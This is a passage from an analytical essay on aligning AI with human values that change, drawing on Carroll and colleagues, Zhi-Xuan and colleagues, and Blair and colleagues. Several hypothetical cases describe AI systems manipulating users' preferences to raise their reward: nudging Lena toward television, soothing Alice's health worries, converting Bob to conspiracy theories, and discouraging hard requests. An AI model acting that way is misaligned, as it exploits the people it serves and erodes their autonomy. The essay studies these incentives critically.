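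The method works well when the chain of reasons ends in something definite. Lena wants to do right by her family, but this could mean presence or security. Until that is settled, a system can't work out how much living at home would contribute to it. De Font-Reaulx defines a person's valuation of an outcome as how she would judge it if she encountered it, which allows her to value things she has never thought about. But Lena might judge the two lives one way after remembering her aunt and the other way after remembering the neighbour who lost his house, in which case the system would have no single judgment to predict.

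Armstrong and Mindermann raised a different problem. They assumed that a person has a reward function and asked whether anyone could find it. If Lena's values are unsettled, even someone who could read her mind would find no answer there yet.

A system that always produces a number will hide this. Suppose Lena's system asks her on twenty different days which career she would choose, and she says the law on ten of them. By the formula, the two careers have equal value for her. If the city firm then adds £500 to its offer and she is as torn as before, as in Chang's argument, the system may wrongly infer that the money is worth nothing to her or that she is choosing at random. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention that such cases can be represented by giving each option a range of values. If the law is worth between 6 and 9 to Lena and teaching between 5 and 8, a small rise in one salary makes neither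 career clearly better.

They also argue that people don't usually have ready-made preferences, but first judge their options by several values, then trade these values off as far as they can, and only then decide. This is close to Dewey's account of deliberation, although it comes from computer science and psychology.

More recent work keeps the values separate but still looks for settled weights. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) designed a method that learns both what each value means in a particular setting and how heavily each agent weighs it. They tested it in two simulations, one of firefighters and one of route choice on a road network like Shanghai's. Explicit weights have a practical advantage, because if Lena could see that her system rated salary as three times as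 important to her as her brother, she could object. But the method gives each agent one set of weights, and in a simulation there are definite weights to find. It may do less well with someone like Dewey's man in need of a suit, whose weights changed as he deliberated.

### The incentive to change what a person wants

If a person's desires can still change, a system meant to satisfy them may get better results by changing them. Lena, for example, could become an advocate who would rate her life at 9, or a teacher who would rate it at 8. The system can get her into a good legal career with a probability of 70% and a good teaching career with a probability of 90%, and she would rate failure in either at 2. But she could also lose interest in both careers and want only to watch television serials. She would then rate her life at 10, and the system can provide that life without help from examiners,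 employers or pupils.

| Who Lena becomes | Rating if it works | Chance that it works | Expected rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advocate | 9 | 70% | 6.9 |
| Teacher | 8 | 90% | 7.4 |
| Serial-watcher | 10 | 100% | 10 |

A system designed to maximise Lena's later satisfaction would steer her towards the serials, even if as a serial-watcher she would rate her life at only 7.5, because it can provide that life so reliably. It need not lie to her or wish to manipulate her. It could recommend a very good episode on Thursday evenings, mention the deadline for teacher training once instead of three times, and reassure her that plenty of people take a year off. If such actions raised its score during training, it would learn to repeat them. The system would then be hardening Lena for the sake of satisfaction, which Dewey warned people against doing to themselves.

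The present Lena would be horrified by a life spent watching serials, but the later Lena would sincerely thank the system. Carroll, Foote and colleagues describe a similar case in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily. The assistant has learned in training that soothing her worries about her health pleases her more than encouraging good habits does, so it helps her enjoy fast food without guilt. She ends up satisfied and approves of what the assistant has done.

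### A formal treatment of changing rewards

In standard reinforcement learning, a system acts in a world with various possible states, and a fixed reward function scores what happens. Carroll and colleagues let the reward function depend on the person's cognitive state, θ (theta), which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each action can change the state of the world, θ, or both. If *s* is the state of the world and *a* the system's action, the reward at time *t* is

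R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})

and the total is the sum of these rewards over time. The designer has to choose which θ to use, because the same event can get a high score from the person at one time and a low score from her at another.

In the main example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but if a system shows him some, he will become a conspiracy theorist who wants more. The first showing scores −100 by his original standards, and every later one scores +100 by his new standards. If doing nothing scores 0, two showings break even and three total −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. A system that scores each moment by Bob's preferences at that moment, and looks at least three steps ahead, will therefore convert him.

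They compared eight ways of choosing the standard:

| Objective | Whose standards count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Favours making her easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Ignores all her earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can lock in her first preferences |
| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have developed without the system | Gives up on helping her develop better ones |
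| Constrained real-time reward | Hers at each moment, if the system leaves their natural development unchanged | May permit almost nothing |
| Myopic reward | Hers now, looking only one step ahead | Makes the system less capable, and it may still influence her |
| Privileged reward | Those of one chosen version of her | Somebody has to choose the version |
| Unambiguous desirability | Those of every version she could become | May permit only inaction |

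A system that scores everything by a person's initial preferences can still have an incentive to change that person. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system starts, it will keep him one, and if he stops believing, it will convert him again. The system may even change the preferences it is serving. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate a poet's life once he had it. A system guided by his initial ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he became.

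Making a system look less far ahead does not always help either. A system that looks only one step ahead has no reason to convert Bob, since the first step loses 100. But it may serve clickbait, which gets more attention now and loses users' trust later. A system that looked further ahead would take the lost trust into account.

The safest of the eight objectives permits a policy only if every version of the person would like its results at least as much as those of doing nothing. In symbols, EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every version θ she could become, where π is the policy, π_noop is doing nothing, and EU_θ is the expected total reward by the standards of θ. Among the policies that pass, the system looks for one that can't be made better for one version of her without making it worse for another. This rule would let Lena's system tell her that her train is cancelled, because every Lena would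 want to know. But if she would become a teacher when the system did nothing, it could not help her into the law, since Lena the teacher rates advocacy at 3. The rule also gives a veto to selves who hardly seem to deserve one, such as the serial-watcher or a Lena who enjoys humiliating people.

Carroll and colleagues found serious faults in all eight objectives. Their toy examples can show that an objective sometimes fails, but not how often it would fail with real people. They also observe that the same mathematics can describe changes we welcome. Suppose Bob hates running, a system coaxes him into running three times, and he comes to love it. The numbers could be the same as before, yet many people would think the system had helped him. So nobody can work out from the reward functions alone which changes a system should bring about.

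This counts against the idea that a machine could avoid value judgments by giving people what they want. A desire-first philosopher can answer that the model leaves out second-order desires. Bob may want to become someone who runs but not someone who believes in conspiracies. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't represent such desires directly, and a system that asked Bob about them would do better than any of the eight. But the conversion may also change Bob's second-order desires, and the designer would again have to decide which of them count.

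### Present, informed and extrapolated wishes

The most obvious basis is what a person wants now. It would protect Lena from becoming the serial-watcher, since she does not now want to be one. But Alice's case shows that "now" is ambiguous. On Monday she asked the assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food, and on Friday she asks it to ignore that instruction and order a burger. Each request expressed what she wanted at the time. Serving her present wishes means ordering the burger, although on Monday she wanted, in part, to be protected from such requests.

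A system could instead act on what a person would want if she were better informed. De Font-Reaulx asks what an AI should do for someone who smokes only because he wrongly believes that smoking is nearly harmless. The system can tell him that smoking is harmful, which is more respectful than acting on a guess about what he would say if he knew. The guess might also be wrong, and he would have no chance to correct it.

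Zhi-Xuan and colleagues regard informed preferences as only a partial solution. This solution works when a person's preferences change because she has learned something. But preferences also change through drift, by an act of will, or when someone takes up a new way of life, and the later preferences are then no better informed than the earlier ones. Lena might also know all the facts about both careers and still want both, a problem that full-information theories of well-being face too.

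In 2004, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made a more ambitious proposal, coherent extrapolated volition. Roughly, an extremely powerful AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were, and would act where those wishes agree. This allows for moral progress, whereas a system that served the actual wishes of a slave-owning society would not.

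Carroll and colleagues classify it as a privileged reward, with the drawbacks they find in all such rewards. Somebody has to decide how to extrapolate, and Carlsmith's doubts about choosing such a procedure apply to a machine as much as to a person. The result may also fit the actual person badly, since Derek's case shows that a system can pursue a chosen set of preferences by changing someone into a person who no longer shares them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that it is far from clear how to put such an abstract principle into practice.

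Still, requiring agreement could help Lena. If all her extrapolated selves warn her against bullying but disagree about a career in law, the system has grounds to discourage the bullying and no grounds to choose her career. Unlike a system that always maximises a single score, it would leave that choice to her.

### The norms of a good assistant

Human advisers often do their jobs well without knowing what would be best for a client. A careers adviser needn't know whether Lena should teach. He should describe both professions accurately, refuse commissions from law firms, and notice when she is asking only about salaries because her father told her to. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly propose that an AI system should follow the norms of its role rather than maximise the satisfaction of anybody's preferences. A general-purpose assistant, for example, should live up to the ideal of a good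 assistant.

On their account, a good assistant doesn't assume that it knows what a person wants, or that what she wants in one setting carries over to another. It recognises that some choices are hard and that neither option may be better. It helps her make an informed choice and doesn't try to optimise her life for her. It understands that her values can take priority over her immediate requests, and it lets those values develop without manipulating her. It also respects other people, so it may refuse to help her harm them.

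They think developers already do something like this without describing it that way. When people compare a chatbot's answers, developers typically ask them which answer is more helpful, truthful or harmless. These are judgments about how well the chatbot does its job, and they may differ from what the same people would want for themselves. A chatbot that learns from such judgments is learning a standard for assistants, not anyone's private reward function.

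Of the bases considered so far, this one suits the self-formation view best, because a system can follow it while Lena's values are still unsettled. But it relies heavily on distinguishing between letting someone's values develop and manipulating them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that an assistant should allow "normatively acceptable" kinds of change, but agree that it isn't obvious how to tell which kinds are acceptable. Their proposal therefore needs the same value judgment as the formal treatment. It makes that judgment easier, since people have long experience of good and bad advisers and know many signs of manipulation, such as concealed interests and false urgency. But norms can also be bad. Lena's family might have thought a good adviser was someone who reminded girls not to ask for much.

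A norm does not remove a bad incentive either. Suppose a designer scores an assistant on how fully it carries out whatever Lena asks. If the assistant also aims for a high total score over many requests, it has an incentive to talk her out of hard requests, because it will score better on easy ones. As a possible remedy, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss designing a system that tries to do well at its current task but has no preference between one series of tasks and another. They say nobody yet knows how to do this on a large scale.

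### Dialogues that help a person reflect

A system could also help Lena work out her own values before it acts on them. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) built a system that does this through conversation. In their first study, 21 people watched short scenes in which a blue figure gathered apples on a six-by-six grid. The grid had four orchards, one owned by the blue figure and three by its neighbours. Each participant had to teach the system what they meant by "respectful" behaviour.

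The system showed participants a few varied scenes and asked them to say whether the figure was being respectful and why. A language model then inferred which features mattered to them and suggested others they might consider. *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024), an earlier account of the same research, gives a simplified example. The system infers that a participant cares whether the figure stays in its own orchard, and asks whether it should also matter if the figure picks up litter or steals apples. Participants could then revise their explanations before the system asked about a scene it could not confidently classify. These conversations averaged 16 minutes. Participants then judged 50 scenes, and the researchers tested the system's predictions on 20 of them.

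The system's balanced accuracy was 68%, compared with 59% for a similar system without the reflective dialogue. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on respectful and disrespectful scenes, so guessing would score 50%. In the second study, nine people considered dilemmas in which a self-driving car must harm one group or another. The system predicted 65% of their choices, compared with 53% without the dialogue. This improvement is very uncertain because the study had only nine people, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 4 to 27 percentage points.

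A conventional neural network trained on 30 of a participant's own judgments gives a useful comparison. It scored 59% in the orchard study, worse than the dialogue system, which had used only four examples. But in the car study it scored 79%, well above the dialogue system's 65% from six examples. So the dialogue seems to help most when there are few examples to learn from. (The 2025 paper says the system used GPT-3.5, an old model by now, so the figures are a poor guide to what a current one could do.)

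The accuracy figures can't show whether the dialogues revealed what people already meant by respect or helped to create it, because participants judged the test scenes *after* the conversation. Suppose a participant had thought only about boundaries until the system mentioned litter, and then decided that litter mattered too. She would consider litter in her later judgments, and a system with a record of the conversation would predict them better than one without, but it would be predicting a definition it had helped her form.

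The interviews suggest that this happened to some people. Five of the 21 participants reconsidered or revised their ideas of respect when the system presented alternatives, while at least one kept their original view. Blair and colleagues take this as a sign that reflection refined people's understanding. They may be right, but the choice-blindness experiments show how readily people adopt and defend views they believe are their own.

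To find out, researchers could ask people to judge the same scenes before and after the dialogue, and assign the system's suggestions at random. Some participants would hear about litter, others about how close the figure comes to its neighbours, and others about something irrelevant, such as whether it moves clockwise. If people adopted whatever they heard, even clockwise movement, the system would be instilling values in them. If they adopted litter but ignored clockwise movement, they would be responding to how good the reasons were. If they ended with the same definition whichever suggestions they heard, they may have already held it before the dialogue.

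Helping to form someone's values is not necessarily wrong. Lena's friend did it when she asked which adults Lena admired. But a friend talks to a few people, while one popular system could make the same suggestions to millions. Rewarding such a system for accurate predictions would also reward it for talking people into simple definitions, which are easier to predict. Blair and colleagues did not train their system this way, but a commercial developer might.

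In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) reviewed 172 papers published up to 2023 and concluded that aligning AI with human values is an ongoing process between people and machines, partly because the machines may shape how those values develop. On that view, Lena's system should keep asking her what she thinks and record its own suggestions so that she can see which of her opinions began with it.

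### When people disagree

Even if a system understood one person perfectly, its actions would affect others. A system that serves several people's present preferences has to combine them somehow. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. If everyone's preferences meet certain standards of consistency, everyone has the same beliefs, and the system prefers whatever everyone prefers, then it must maximise a weighted sum:

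U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

Here U₁(x) is the value of outcome *x* to the first person and w₁ is the weight that the system gives her. The theorem doesn't determine what the weights should be. Suppose Lena's whole family shares one system. If she stays at home, her brother gains 5 units, each parent gains 2 and Lena loses 6. With equal weights the total is 5 + 2 + 2 − 6 = 3, so the system should encourage her to stay. If her wishes about her own career count double, the total is 9 − 12 = −3, so it should encourage her to go. Whoever sets the weights therefore decides which choice the system encourages, and has to judge how much say a family should have in a daughter's career.

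Developers who train one system on many people's comparisons also combine those people's preferences, often without saying how. If most of those people fail to notice that a joke demeans a minority, the system will learn to treat the joke as harmless. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the people such material would hurt most, or in some cases a veto to those with a special claim, such as authors whose work a system might copy.

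Better information settles only the disagreements that rest on mistakes. Lena and her mother could agree about the hours, the salary and the distance and still disagree about what a daughter owes her parents. Coherent extrapolated volition allows for this by acting only where people's extrapolated wishes agree. Given the earlier doubts about whether rational people would all want the same things, it might act only on fairly obvious matters. Existing arrangements, including unjust ones, would continue wherever it did not act.

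When a system learns values from a group, people's later satisfaction is the most dangerous basis, because the system could end a dispute by changing one side, for example by teaching witnesses to put up with sneers. Carroll and colleagues suggest that their model could be extended to the changing values of whole societies, where a system would presumably have the same incentive to change people, but on a larger scale.

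Reflective dialogues reveal disagreements but don't resolve them. In the orchard study, only one pair of participants relied on the same set of features, and a neural network trained on everyone's judgments combined scored 48%, no better than guessing. In the car study, where people agreed more, a network trained on the combined judgments scored 77%, almost as well as networks trained on individual participants. Blair and colleagues conclude that people really mean different things by respect. That is likely, though some of the disagreement may have come from the dialogues, since different participants could have heard different suggestions.

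Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected by each kind of system to negotiate the norms it should follow. People can agree on such norms without sharing any goals, just as advocates on opposite sides of a case follow the same rules of court. The negotiation can still go wrong, because some people will have little bargaining power and others, like Lena dividing money with her cousin, will have learned to ask for too little.

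But this approach does make the system consider other people's claims, even when it is helping a single user. Suppose that Lena has become an advocate and asks her system to draft questions that will make a frightened witness cry. A system that served only her present wishes would draft them, and so would one that served her later satisfaction, if winning would please her. An assistant bound by rules that advocates and witnesses had written together would probably refuse, no matter which version of Lena was asking.
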